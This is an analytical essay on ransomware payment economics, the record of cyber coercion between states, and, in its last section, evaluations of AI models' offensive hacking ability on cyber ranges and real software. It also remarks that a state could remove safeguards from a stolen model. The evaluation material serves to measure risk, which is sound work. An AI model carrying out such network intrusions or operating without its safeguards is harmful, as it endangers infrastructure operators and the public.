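The pipeline stayed closed for four days after the payment. Employees ran a few stretches by hand and drove 29,000 miles looking for physical damage. They began to restart the whole system on the evening of Wednesday 12 May. By then drivers had panic-bought fuel, some filling rubbish bags with petrol, and prices had reached their highest level in more than six years. One senator said nearly 16,000 filling stations had no fuel. The federal government declared a state of emergency in 17 states, according to Kramer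 Levin's *DOJ Seizes Millions in Ransom Paid to Colonial Pipeline Hackers*.

#### What DarkSide gained

On 13 May DarkSide's operators told their affiliates that the group had lost access to its servers and was closing because of pressure from the United States. On 7 June the Department of Justice announced that it had seized 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin. Investigators had traced the payment through bitcoin's public ledger to an address for which the FBI held the private key, which works like a password. Bitcoin's price had fallen, so the seized coins were worth only about $2.3 million.

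That left the attackers with 11.3 bitcoin, or roughly $400,000 at the June price. According to Robinson's *US Authorities Seize the Affiliate's Share of the DarkSide Ransom*, the seized coins were most of the affiliate's share, so whoever broke into Colonial earned almost nothing. DarkSide's operators lost more. Robinson's company, Elliptic, which traces blockchain payments, found that DarkSide had collected over $90 million since October 2020, or more than $10 million a month.

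The attention destroyed DarkSide's profitable brand, but it probably did not end many of its members' careers. The gang said it had lost its servers, but it could have invented that story to disappear with its partners' money, and several affiliates did complain that they had not received their share. In 2022 the FBI linked many of the developers and money launderers of a newer gang, BlackCat, to DarkSide.

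### When does paying make sense?

A victim who looks only at its own costs should pay when

R + K < sL.

R is the ransom, and K is the cost of having paid, including fees, bad publicity and a higher chance of another attack. L is the loss the victim would avoid if the attacker kept its promise, and s is the chance that it does. This condition is a special case of the earlier one for any threat, C < (p − q)H, where the cost of complying, C, is R + K. If the harm is certain to continue unless the attacker ends it, then p = 1 and s = 1 − q.

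L covers only the losses that payment can still prevent, so it is easy to overestimate. Blount expected the attack to cost Colonial tens of millions of dollars, but much of that money went to rebuilding systems, which the company had to do whether or not it paid the ransom.

To estimate L on the night of 7 May, suppose the only danger was that Colonial's backups would fail, with probability b. Colonial Pipeline Company's accounts show a net income of $468 million for 2018, or about $1.28 million a day. The other figures are mostly guesses.

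| Term | Value for Colonial | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| R, the ransom | $4.4 million | Known |
| K, the cost of having paid | $1 million | Assumed |
| s, the chance of getting a working key | 0.8 | Assumed |
| Extra days closed if the backups fail and there is no key | 21 | Assumed |
| Profit lost per day | $1.28 million | 2018 net income divided by 365 |
| L, the expected loss avoided | b × $26.9 million | 21 days of lost profit, times the chance that the backups fail |

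The left side comes to $5.4 million and the right side to b × $21.5 million, so paying made sense if Blount thought the backups had more than about a one in four chance of failing. The true threshold may be lower. Colonial still had to pay most of its costs while the pipeline was closed, so it probably lost more per day than its usual daily profit.

In hindsight, b was close to zero and the payment achieved very little, but Blount could not have known this at the time. He told the senators that it takes days to see what hackers have done to a system, and that Mandiant had needed days to go through even good backups. The ransom note set a deadline after which the price would double to $9.6 million, and at that price the same calculation gives a threshold of about one in two. A victim who waits to learn whether the backups work may therefore save the whole ransom or have to pay twice as much.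 DarkSide's leverage came largely from this uncertainty, which was greatest in the first hours.

Insurance makes paying much easier to justify. Blount told a House committee that he expected Colonial's insurer to cover the ransom. If the company had been sure of coverage, R would have been zero for Colonial, and a 5 percent chance of failed backups would have been enough to justify paying.

The calculation also changes if we count the public's losses. Colonial normally carried 100 million gallons a day. If each missing gallon cost drivers, airlines and others just ten cents, the public would have lost $10 million a day, about eight times the company's lost profit, and the threshold would fall to about 3 percent. This supports Blount's claim that he paid for the good of the country. But the public also bears part of K, because every ransom helps to fund attacks on others, and I have no good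 figure for that cost. Blount had none either.

### Change Healthcare and Ireland's health service

In 2024, BlackCat carried out a far costlier attack on Change Healthcare, which belongs to the American insurer UnitedHealth and passes claims and payments between insurers, doctors and pharmacies. As at Colonial, the hackers used a stolen password on a remote-access system that required no second proof of identity. They broke in on 12 February, copied data, and then locked the systems on 21 February, according to *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024). UnitedHealth then disconnected Change's data centres to stop the ransomware from spreading.

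Witty, UnitedHealth's chief executive, decided to pay the ransom, which The Record's *UnitedHealth CEO confirms company paid $22 million ransom in heated Senate hearing* puts at $22 million. He told senators that protecting personal information had been the overriding priority, so the company was paying at least partly to keep the data from being published. It still had to rebuild Change's systems from scratch. Ten weeks after the attack, payment processing had returned to only 86 percent of its earlier level, and UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion to clinics and hospitals that were short of cash.

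The payment also failed to keep the stolen data private. The negotiators had paid BlackCat's operators for a promise that depended on the affiliate who had carried out the attack and still had the data. The operators kept the whole ransom and shut down, leaving the affiliate unpaid. In April a second gang, RansomHub, demanded another payment and published samples of patients' records.

UnitedHealth expected the attack to reduce its 2024 profit by up to $1.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk* (2024). The ransom was about 1.4 percent of that. If a payment could have prevented the entire loss, even a small chance of success would have justified making it. But most of the loss was already unavoidable, and it is hard to know in advance that s is low.

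Ireland's government refused to pay when a gang called Conti locked the public health service's computers on 14 May 2021, a week after the attack on Colonial. The service switched off all its systems, and hospitals went back to paper and cancelled many appointments. Press reports put the ransom at about $20 million. Six days after the attack, Conti handed over a decryption key for free but still threatened to publish patients' data.

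Even with the key, the health service needed until September to restore nearly all its systems. A review by the consultancy PwC found that without the key the service might have lost some data for good, because it copied its backups to offline tape only periodically. Ireland's refusal to pay therefore doesn't show that a hospital system can easily recover without the attacker's help. Conti never gave a convincing reason for giving the key away. It may have worried about the police, since governments were already angry about Colonial and the attack had hit hospitals during a pandemic.

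### How many victims pay, and how much

No one has a complete count of ransomware attacks, because many victims don't disclose them. The published figures come from companies that each see a different part of the problem.

Among the extortion victims Coveware assists, the share who paid fell to a record low in the second quarter of 2026, according to the firm's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). The report gives no overall percentage, but it must be below the 23 percent of late 2025, which was a record low when TechRadar's *The end of ransomware* reported it. Among victims who faced only the exposure of stolen data, 15 percent paid.

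Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports a much higher figure: 48 percent of victims whose data the attackers had encrypted paid. The security company surveyed 2,158 victims in 17 countries between January and March 2026. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that the blockchain analysts Chainalysis found a rate between the two, 28.8 percent for 2025, compared with 78.9 percent in 2022.

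| Source | Period | Basis | Share who paid | Size of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | April to June 2026 | The firm's own cases | Record low; 15% for data theft alone | Average $1,880,612, median $150,000 |
| Coveware, via TechRadar | July to September 2025 | The firm's own cases | 23%; 19% for data theft alone | Average $376,941, median $140,000 |
| Chainalysis, via Computing | 2025 | Payments visible on blockchains | 28.8% | Median nearly $60,000 |
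| Sophos | Survey in early 2026 | 2,158 victims in 17 countries | 48% of those with encrypted data | |

Much of the gap between Coveware's and Sophos' figures probably arises because they count different victims. Sophos leaves out victims whose data was stolen but remained usable, who have less reason to pay. Coveware's clients have also hired professional help, and may be better at recovering without the attacker. Chainalysis can count only the payments it recognises.

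The average payment in Coveware's latest quarter is a poor guide to what a typical victim pays. It rose by 176 percent in three months while the median halved. Coveware attributes the jump to a few very large payments, mainly from law firms, after a gang called Silent Ransom threatened to publish their clients' secrets. The sample also seems small. Coveware's percentages for industries and company sizes all fit a total of 99 cases, and if that is right, fewer than 23 victims paid. Payments from one or two rich law firms could then raise the average a lot.

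The decline in payment for stolen data is easier to trust because victims have a good reason not to pay. They can test a decryption key, but they cannot check that a criminal has deleted every copy of a file. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found that it still had data victims had paid it to delete. In June 2026 a gang stole customer records from the software company Klue and reportedly received a ransom. Another group then turned out to have samples of the data. The law firms that paid Silent Ransom may have known this and paid anyway, since a large enough L can make up for a low s.

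### From a ransom to a political demand

Ransomware works as coercion partly because the demand is small compared with the harm. Sophos puts the average cost of recovery at $1.7 million, excluding any ransom, while the median payment in Coveware's cases is $150,000. The samples differ, but the gap is large. Coveware's *Insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025) reports that the Akira gang generally demands less than its competitors and gets paid more often than average. Money also suits this kind of bargain because a company can negotiate the amount down, transfer it in a day and perhaps recover it from an insurer. A government that gives up territory or control over its army has no insurer to compensate it and cannot complete the transfer as quickly.

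An attacker could also keep a political demand small, such as the release of a prisoner or the end of a sanction. A small demand would be more likely to succeed, but it would take many such concessions to add up to political control.

Whether a victim pays also depends on who decides. Blount could authorise the payment on the first evening and keep it secret, and he answered only to his company's board. A national government usually needs ministers to agree and then has to defend the decision in public, and giving in can end a politician's career. Ireland's government publicly refused to pay, as did Costa Rica's when Conti attacked it in 2022.

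Governments do not always refuse extortion on principle, though. In Sophos' survey, 72 percent of state and local governments paid, the highest share of any sector. Local governments often run essential services on small budgets, and a ransom may be cheaper for them than weeks without those services. A mayor who pays criminals also faces only brief criticism and stays in office, whereas a political demand may threaten the mayor's hold on the office.

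Ransomware also does harm that the attacker can partly undo. An attacker who shuts down a power station can let it restart, but cannot bring back patients who died during the outage or repair a broken turbine. The more severe and lasting the damage, the less the attacker can offer to undo.

DarkSide caused much more harm than it could turn into ransom. The gang had demanded $4.8 million before the pipeline shut down, and the shortages that disrupted life for millions of people did not increase its payment. The shortages mainly drew in the White House, the FBI and the Justice Department. Criminals can avoid that attention by choosing little-known victims, but an attacker who wants a national government to change its policy needs the government's attention and has to survive its response.

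Finally, the victim has to believe that paying will work. Gangs earn that belief by building a record with many victims. Colonial consulted experts who had dealt with DarkSide before and could judge how it usually behaved. A state that makes a single large demand has no such record of restoring what it has disabled. It has advantages over a gang, because it has diplomats, signs treaties and will still exist in ten years. But it can use its reputation only if it admits to the attack, which invites retaliation.

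Reputation also restrains an attacker only while the attacker expects to need it again. BlackCat had good reason to treat its affiliates fairly until a single $22 million ransom made it more profitable to cheat them and disappear. A state that expects its AI lead to last a few months, and wants one very large concession before it ends, would have a similar incentive to break its word.

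## Using cyberattacks to coerce governments

Ransomware gangs regularly win concessions from companies, but states rarely win them through cyberattacks on other states. In a dataset of 433 cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2020, fewer than 3 percent produced a concession. That figure overstates how often coercion fails, because most of the incidents were espionage and involved no demands. But explicit attempts at coercion have also had little success, and whether faster attacks would change that depends on why they fail. Better AI can make up for a shortage of skilled hackers, but it does not make governments value their territory or authority any less.

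### What a threat needs

In *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, Borghard and Lonergan (2017) asked whether cyber operations could meet four conditions taken from older work on coercion and close to Schelling's: clear communication, harm that outweighs what the target gains by resisting, a credible threat, and reassurance that compliance will prevent the harm. In the inequality C < (p − q)H, the target needs clear communication to know what C is, credibility raises p, and reassurance lowers q.

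A cyberattack is a poor way to communicate the attacker's intentions. An intruder in a power company's network may be stealing documents or preparing a blackout, and the two look alike for a long time. The attacker can explain its intentions, but then it usually has to identify itself.

Erik Gartzke's *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) makes the best-known argument that cyberattacks do too little harm to coerce governments. Gartzke expected victims to repair most of the damage quickly and fairly cheaply. A government also can't recover its losses from an outage by giving in, so only the prospect of further harm should affect its decision. *Invisible Digital Front* (Kostyuk and Zhukov 2017) points out that to maintain that threat, the attacker has to keep finding new vulnerabilities as defenders fix the old ones.

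Reassuring the victim that compliance will end the attacks may be the hardest condition to meet. Nobody can confirm that a hacker has left a network the way satellites can confirm that an army has left a border, so a victim that complies may suspect that the attacker has kept access for the next demand. This is an extreme form of a problem that affects all coercion. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* calls it the "assurance dilemma": whatever a coercer does to make its threat more severe and more believable also makes its promise to stop less believable.

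Borghard and Lonergan concluded that cyber power has limited coercive value alone but can add a good deal to other kinds of pressure. They considered six strategies from the literature on war and thought only attrition, denial and decapitation were likely to work with the technology of the time. Attrition wears down an opponent's forces, denial stops them from achieving their aims, and decapitation cuts them off from their leaders. Punishment, in which the attacker hurts civilians until their government gives way, was not among the three, though it is what people usually have in mind when they imagine an attacker turning off a country's electricity and dictating terms.

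### The disclosure problem

An attacker can make its threat credible by proving that it has access, but the target can learn from the proof what to fix. Gartzke imagines a foreign power that can switch off a country's mobile phones at will. The government may think the threat is a bluff unless it sees a demonstration, but a demonstration lets engineers look for the hole and close it. Gartzke therefore calls cyber capabilities "use and lose". Stealth aircraft, by contrast, remained useful after the United States revealed them, because other countries were slow to develop countermeasures.

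The size of the problem depends on how much the target can fix. Suppose that reassurance is perfect, so q = 0. Before a demonstration, the target thinks it will suffer the harm H with probability p₀ if it refuses. The demonstration raises that probability to p₁ but lets the target remove a share f of the harm. The threat becomes stronger if

p₁(1 − f) > p₀.

If a demonstration raises the probability from 30 to 90 percent, the attacker gains from it as long as the target can remove less than two thirds of the harm. In Gartzke's example, the attacker has only one vulnerability to exploit, so the target can remove nearly all of the harm and the demonstration destroys the threat.

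An attacker that knows of many vulnerabilities in a target's systems can reveal one and still attack through the others. *Swaggering in Cyberspace* (Neuman and Poznansky, 2016) proposes that the attacker privately send the target's leaders its demand and the details of one zero-day in their systems, without exploiting it. The leaders can fix that flaw, but they learn something about the attacker's other capabilities and see that it cares enough to sacrifice something valuable. Because the threat is private, they can give in without public embarrassment.

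Neuman and Poznansky acknowledge that disclosing a zero-day might expose related tools and that the target might misread the disclosure. Their idea also depends on zero-days being expensive. An attacker that can find new ones cheaply proves little about its resolve by giving one away, though it may still convince the target that it has many more.

An attacker also loses less by disclosing a flaw when the defender is slow to fix it. Operators of a power station or a water plant may have to wait for a planned shutdown before they can install a fix, and old equipment may never get one. Gartzke's argument applies best when the victim can find and repair the flaw within days.

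### Estonia and the problem of anonymity

An attacker that hides its identity is harder to punish, but it also has trouble getting concessions. Gartzke points out that a victim can't surrender to an unknown attacker. The victim also can't negotiate with the attacker, judge its promises, or be sure that whoever makes the demand carried out the attack. The attacker can partly solve this by privately admitting responsibility while denying it in public. A victim may also guess whose interests an attack serves without knowing who launched it.

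Estonia had little trouble guessing why it was attacked in 2007. That April, its government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, over Russian protests. Riots broke out among the Russian-speaking minority, and for about three weeks attackers flooded the websites of ministries, newspapers and banks with traffic. A visiting delegation from the Russian parliament called for the Estonian government to resign. Russia also cut rail shipments of oil products through Estonia, officially because of track repairs.

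The Russian government denied any part in the cyberattacks. An Estonian court convicted and fined one person, a student. A member of a pro-Kremlin youth movement later claimed that he and his friends had taken part. If Russia was responsible, its denial meant that it could not offer to stop the attacks in exchange for anything.

The Estonian government kept the memorial in the military cemetery where it had moved it, and did not resign. In 2008 NATO members opened a cyber defence centre in Tallinn. Gartzke uses Estonia to argue that cyberattacks have more effect when a strong state can back them with diplomatic and military pressure. Such backing may have made the attacks more alarming to Estonians, but Russia could apply both kinds of pressure and still got no concession. The attacks also did little harm, since a bank can survive its website going down for hours.

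### Sony and Costa Rica

North Korea had more success coercing a company. In June 2014 it threatened "merciless" retaliation over *The Interview*, a Sony comedy about a plot to assassinate Kim Jong Un. In November hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace wiped computers at Sony Pictures and began publishing its emails, salaries and unreleased films. They demanded that Sony withdraw the film. In mid-December, after the large American cinema chains refused to show it, Sony cancelled the release. The FBI blamed North Korea two days later, and President Obama called the cancellation a mistake. Sony then released the film online and in a few hundred independent cinemas.

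In *On Cyber Coercion*, Sharp (2017) considers the attack on Sony largely a success for North Korea. It changed the film's release, cost Sony about $80 million and led a top executive to step down, while North Korea faced only some mostly symbolic sanctions. Sharp thinks such operations work by harming the victim and dividing its leaders until giving in is less painful than holding out.

Sharp's further claim that the attack reduced the film's audience is less certain. About two million people watched the film online over the holiday weekend, and the cinemas that showed it had room for at most 1.2 million more, for a total of no more than about 3.2 million. A normal release on 2,000 screens would have drawn about 3.6 million people over the same four days if the cinemas had been half full, but only 2.4 million if they had been a third full. In the second case, the attack may well have increased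 the audience.

Sony is also a doubtful example of *cyber* coercion. The cinemas pulled out after the hackers threatened physical violence, warning filmgoers to remember 11 September 2001. The hack made the threat more believable and left Sony's managers exhausted, but we can't tell whether they would have cancelled the film over leaked emails alone. The demand was also small, since Sony could give up a comedy without endangering its survival.

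Costa Rica's government refused a larger demand. In April 2022 the Conti gang, which had also attacked Ireland's health service, locked computers at the finance ministry and asked for $10 million. The ministry had to shut down its tax and customs systems, so importers went back to paper and goods piled up at the ports. The outgoing president, Carlos Alvarado, refused to pay. His successor, Rodrigo Chaves, took office on 8 May, declared a national emergency and also refused. Conti doubled its demand, urged Costa Ricans to demonstrate in favor of paying and said it was determined to overthrow the government.

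Costa Ricans did not rise up. At the end of May another gang, Hive, attacked the social security agency, and hospitals had to cancel appointments, but the government still did not pay. It restored the main tax and customs systems in June. The United States, which had offered up to $10 million for information on Conti's leaders, later gave Costa Rica $25 million to rebuild and protect its networks.

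One business estimate put the losses at about $30 million a day. If that is roughly right, the first ransom equalled eight hours of disruption. A company comparing only these two numbers would have paid, but the government presumably doubted that Conti would keep its word, and it had to consider how voters and other gangs would see a payment. Conti had also called for the newly elected president's overthrow, which made paying look like submission. He may even have gained politically from standing up to foreign criminals.

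But Costa Rica is weak evidence about what a determined state could achieve, because Conti was falling apart and probably never meant its threat to bring down the government. The gang had declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, somebody had leaked its internal messages, and victims feared that paying it would violate sanctions. The security firm AdvIntel concluded that Conti attacked Costa Rica mainly for publicity while its members moved to other groups.

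### Counting concessions

Individual cases can mislead, so Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness built the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, a list of publicly known cyber operations between pairs of rival states. According to Newsome's (2018) critical review, their book *Cyber Strategy* (2018) examines 192 episodes and finds that 5.7 percent led to a concession. The researchers count a concession only if the target visibly changed its behaviour in the way the attacker intended.

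They have since extended the list. Valeriano and Jensen (2019) use a version with 272 operations in *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, and Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* presents one with 433.

| Source | Period | Operations | Share with a concession | Concessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cyber Strategy*, via Newsome | 2000–2014 | 192 | 5.7% | 11 (calculated) |
| Valeriano and Jensen | 2000–2016 | 272 | 4% | 11 |
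| Modern War Institute | 2000–2020 | 433 | 2.8% | 12 (calculated) |

The researchers added 241 operations to the list after the book, more than doubling it, but the number of concessions hardly changed, so almost none of the new operations seem to have produced one.

Even in the eleven cases where the 2019 version records a concession, the attacker also used diplomacy, sanctions or military threats. Most of these concessions came from long American counterespionage campaigns, usually against China or Russia. Valeriano and Jensen write that the United States retaliated covertly against Chinese hacking but also negotiated a 2015 agreement to limit economic espionage. It is hard to say how much the retaliation contributed to that agreement.

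Newsome's main objection is that most of the operations were not attempts to compel anyone, so it is no surprise that they didn't. This is a good objection, since 148 of the 272 operations were espionage. If we leave those out and generously credit all eleven concessions to the remaining 124, the rate rises to 9 percent. Only 35 operations tried to degrade or destroy something, and according to the book, attacks of this kind are the ones that tend to win concessions. If all eleven concessions came from this group, the rate would be 31 percent. The true figure is probably lower, but the 4 percent rate across all 272 operations is clearly not the chance that a serious attempt at coercion will succeed.

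Newsome also disputes the coding of Sony as a failure, but counting it as a success would raise the book's figure only from 5.7 to about 6.3 percent. Such judgements can matter much more, as they did in research on economic sanctions. A well-known study counted 40 successes in 115 cases, but when the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined them in 1997, he accepted only five of the 40.

#### Cyberattacks and fighting in Ukraine

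Kostyuk and Zhukov (2019) looked for battlefield coercion in the Ukrainian conflict. They collected data on 1,841 cyberattacks by the two sides between August 2013 and February 2016, along with 26,289 acts of physical violence. They excluded pure propaganda and required more than one source for each event. If the cyberattacks worked as coercion, the other side's violence should have fallen soon after a surge in attacks. An increase would have meant that the attacks provoked the enemy.

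The study found that cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting, and that hackers on both sides had trouble even reacting to events at the front. The same analysis of Syria's civil war, covering 682 cyberattacks and 9,282 acts of violence, gave similar results.

The study covers far more events than any set of case studies could, but most were simple attacks, such as flooding a website with traffic, that are unlikely to make soldiers under fire retreat. The finding is therefore strong evidence about harassment but weak evidence about what would happen if one side could shut down the other's railways for a month. The state dataset has the same gap, since no incident up to 2020 scored above six on its ten-point severity scale.

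### Threats that leave no record

A perfectly successful threat would not appear in these datasets. The attacker would send a private message, the target would comply and give another reason for its new policy, and no attack would take place. The threats in a list of attacks are therefore mostly ones that failed, and the list also includes many operations that weren't threats. A contributor to an H-Diplo/ISSF scholars' roundtable on such data concluded that researchers have to use what they have and adjust their inferences.

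Raising the success rate in the 433-incident dataset to one in four would require about 128 undiscovered concessions and no undiscovered failures, or about six secret concessions a year for 21 years. Governments do keep secrets, but officials retire, write memoirs and talk to journalists, and opposition parties would want to expose a humiliating deal. It seems likely that a few successes have stayed hidden, but not more than a hundred. Some threats must also have failed in secret, which would lower the rate.

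Deterrence is harder to rule out, because a government that decides not to act leaves even less evidence. The group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon may be preparing a threat of this kind. In February 2024 American agencies reported that these hackers, who work for the Chinese state, had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that the hackers were positioning themselves to disrupt infrastructure during a crisis or war with the United States. China denies this.

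In its 2023 threat assessment, cited in *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2023), American intelligence expected China to consider attacking American infrastructure if it thought war was imminent. The attacks would aim to slow decisions in Washington, cause panic and interfere with troop movements. Interfering with troop movements is brute force rather than coercion, because it would work even if no American official felt intimidated.

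China has made no public demand. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials made indirect remarks about the intrusions at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, and that the Americans present took these as an admission and a warning over Taiwan. If they were right, China used the intrusions to threaten the United States privately while still denying them in public.

The American agencies also helped China by announcing the intrusions, which made its threat credible, though they told companies how to look for the hackers too. The public doesn't know how much access the hackers still have. China would only be asking the United States to stay out of a war, which is easier than getting a government to make a concession. But the threat may fail when it matters most. Lonergan and Poznansky think that attacks on American infrastructure are just as likely to unite the public as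 to divide it. They add that China might attack anyway, because it has few other ways to reach the American mainland.

### Cyberattack as support for force

Gartzke argues more broadly that temporary damage has political value mainly when someone exploits it before the victim recovers. If Japan's bombs at Pearl Harbor had only disabled the American ships for a few days or weeks, he reasons, Japan would have started a war with the United States and gained almost nothing from the surprise, unless it could invade the mainland at once. He therefore expects cyberattacks to favour states that already have strong armies.

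Thomas Rid was similarly sceptical in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012). He argued that an act of war must be violent, serve as a means to an end and have a political purpose. No known cyberattack met all three criteria, so he classed such attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion. John Stone replied in *Cyber War Will Take Place!* (2013) that war requires force but not necessarily bloodshed. The dispute is useful for lawyers and generals, but it settles little about coercion, because a threat can coerce a government without counting as war.

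Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 mostly supported Gartzke's argument, though some analysts had expected a wave of cyberattacks to break Ukraine's will to fight. A Carnegie Endowment study found that disruptive and destructive cyberattacks may have helped Russia a little at the start but caused negligible damage afterwards. The disruption of Viasat satellite modems may have hampered Ukrainian communications during the battle for Kyiv, but this is unconfirmed.

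The American raid on Caracas on 3 January 2026 may be a more successful example. Much of the city lost power as helicopters brought in the troops who seized President Nicolás Maduro. President Trump attributed the outage to "a certain expertise that we have", and General Dan Caine, the most senior American military officer, said that Cyber Command had helped clear the way. American officials later told The New York Times that a cyberattack had cut the electricity. The outage lasted a few minutes for most residents, but up to 36 hours in some neighbourhoods near the military base where Maduro was staying.

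The public evidence of a cyberattack consists of statements by officials, who have reason to advertise what their hackers can do. American aircraft were also bombing targets in and around the city, so physical damage may have caused some of the outages, especially the longer ones. It is reasonable to believe that hackers contributed to the blackout, but not that they caused all of it.

Either way, the blackout served the raid and was not used to coerce Maduro. The United States had spent months pressing him to leave office, and he had refused. On the night of the raid, nobody offered to restore power in exchange for his surrender. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022) describes how an attacker can use such operations to disrupt radar so that its forces approach unseen, or to disturb the enemy's communications. A few minutes of darkness can be enough for this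 because the soldiers are already on their way. Without soldiers, even a highly skilled hacking team would have had no use for such a short blackout.

### Skill and politics

Lonergan and Poznansky think both enthusiasts and sceptics expect too much of cyberattacks. Bombing and sanctions also often fail to coerce, and leaders use them anyway because their other options are worse. If cyber coercion fails mainly for the same reasons as other coercion, better hacking will not help much. But if it fails because hacking is hard, AI could make it succeed more often than it has in the past.

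Several of these obstacles exist because skilled hackers are scarce. The disclosure problem arises because an attacker has few ways into a target and needs months to find another. The harm is brief because a small team can't keep attacking faster than the defenders repair. Kostyuk and Zhukov note that hackers need time to study a target and write code for it, which makes it difficult to time an attack to a negotiation or a battle. A lack of skill also makes attacks less precise, and an attacker that can't control its software can't spare a victim who complies. An attacker with many more capable hackers, human or artificial, could reduce all of these obstacles.

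Greater skill at cyberattacks does not reduce what a government loses by conceding. Neuman and Poznansky, who are optimistic about cyber coercion, write that the United States would not give up Hawaii to avoid a blackout, and they expect such threats to work only on lesser interests. However skilled the attacker, the victim can still retaliate with missiles or sanctions once it knows who is responsible. Voters may punish a leader who gives in, and a foreign attack may make them more willing to endure hardship.

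Greater skill can both help and hinder an attacker in reassuring its victim. A skilled attacker can design a reversible attack, as ransomware gangs do, but the better it is at breaking in, the less the victim can trust it to stay out. Suppose a victim sees a 30 percent chance of harm if it refuses a weak attacker's demand (p = 0.3) and a 10 percent chance if it complies (q = 0.1), so p − q is 0.2. A much stronger attacker might raise p to 0.9. If q stayed the same, the difference would grow to 0.8 and the attacker could demand four times as much for the same harm. But if q rose to 0.6, the difference would be only 0.3. Most of the attacker's extra power to hurt would then bring no extra leverage, unless it could credibly commit to leaving a compliant victim alone.

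## What AI changes in preparing and scaling attacks

Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that AI will remove much of the shortage of skilled hackers. Michael Sulmeyer was the Pentagon's first assistant secretary for cyber policy, and the American research organisation RAND published the paper in July.

Sulmeyer finds that states have almost always used cyber weapons for narrow, tactical purposes, although people have long called them strategic, meaning that they could have broad and lasting effects on another country. Sulmeyer gives three reasons: attackers have had trouble predicting what their operations would do, complex rules about classified information have hindered them, and they have lacked the experts to run sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer expects AI to affect all three limits, but mainly the shortage of experts.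 The public evidence fits this view, though partly because expertise is the easiest of the three to test.

### The shortage of experts

A sophisticated cyberattack needs people who can find flaws, write exploits, move through a network undetected and understand the equipment they are targeting. Few people can do all this, and each can work on only a few targets at once. An attacker with an equally skilled AI agent could run as many copies as the attacker's computers allow.

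AISI tests AI agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, is a company network that takes 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

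A newer version of the same model finished 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range that includes operational technology, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in the office part of that network, so its failure there was little evidence of how well it could handle industrial equipment. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest was Zero Energy, the company network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into in just over five hours.

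| Range | Model | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
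| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A fault in the testing equipment prevented a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the computing cost of the fastest run at about $50 and reports that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent, but the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck.

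Scores on long attacks can jump like this after a small gain in reliability. If each of 32 steps succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds with probability r³². Raising reliability per step from 96.3 to 98.4 percent would then double the attack's success rate from 30 to 60 percent. Real agents can go back and retry, so the steps are not independent, but the same arithmetic suggests why longer operations are harder to automate. At 98.4 percent per step, a 100-step attack would succeed only about one time in five.

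Attackers can make up for some of the skill they lack by spending more money on running a model. When AISI tested Mythos Preview, it limited each run to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and scores were still rising at that limit. An attacker who paid for more tokens could expect better results.

The ranges were also easier to attack than real targets. In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the model started with access to the network, no defenders were watching, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have triggered alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks. Zero Energy had stronger security but also lacked defenders. That test ran without OpenAI's safeguards, so a customer could not simply repeat the attack with the public version, but a state that trained or stole a model could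 remove the safeguards.

Some of these doubts do not apply to tests on real products. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular asked models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14 and 17 percent in each of these groups. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. Neither model solved any challenge in the top group, which Irregular calls Elite. Attacks on a well-defended government would presumably require skills at that level at least sometimes.

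#### Studies by security companies

Two other studies come from companies that sell security services and benefit when customers worry about AI. One of them, Frenos, gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to write a complete attack plan for reaching a specific goal. The models made 2,520 attempts in total. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of the models succeeded about 90 percent of the time.

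The other results are odd. Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 percent of their attempts, while the best foreign open-weight model managed 36.2 percent and the best American one 5.2 percent. Perhaps some models refused the task, but outsiders cannot check because Frenos has not named them. More importantly, a plan still has to be turned into a working attack. Frenos also gave the models information about the targets of the kind that Stuxnet's makers spent years collecting. But it used fairly simple software to guide the models, so they could do better with more help.

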